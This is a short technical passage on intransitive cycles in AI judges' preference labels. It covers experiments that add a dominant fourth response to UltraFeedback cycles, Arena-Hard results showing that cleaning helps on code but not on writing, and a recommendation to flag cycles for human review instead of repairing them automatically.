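A filter that enforces one order also removes genuine disagreement. Huang and colleagues built cycles of three responses from UltraFeedback by switching criteria between pairs, as in the earlier test, and added a fourth response that beats all three. Models that could represent cycles first learned to recognise the fourth response, which raised their accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. They then learned the cycle and reached 100 per cent.

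Cleaning these labels would keep the fourth response in first place but delete a correct label from the cycle. To tell such cycles from ones caused by errors, *Taming the Judge* suggests using several judges or looking for cycles that recur across prompts.

The Arena-Hard results suggest that cleaning is riskiest on writing, where a response can be better in one way and worse in another. Compared with raw win rates, cleaning raised the score by 4.2 points on code, where cycles usually come from judges' mistakes. On writing, the score fell by 0.5 points, which is well within the noise.

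When cycles are rare, as in the summary study, cleaning changes few labels. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to find documents that a person should check, instead of repairing the labels automatically. Human review costs more per document, but a person can tell whether the judge made a mistake or the summaries have different strengths.
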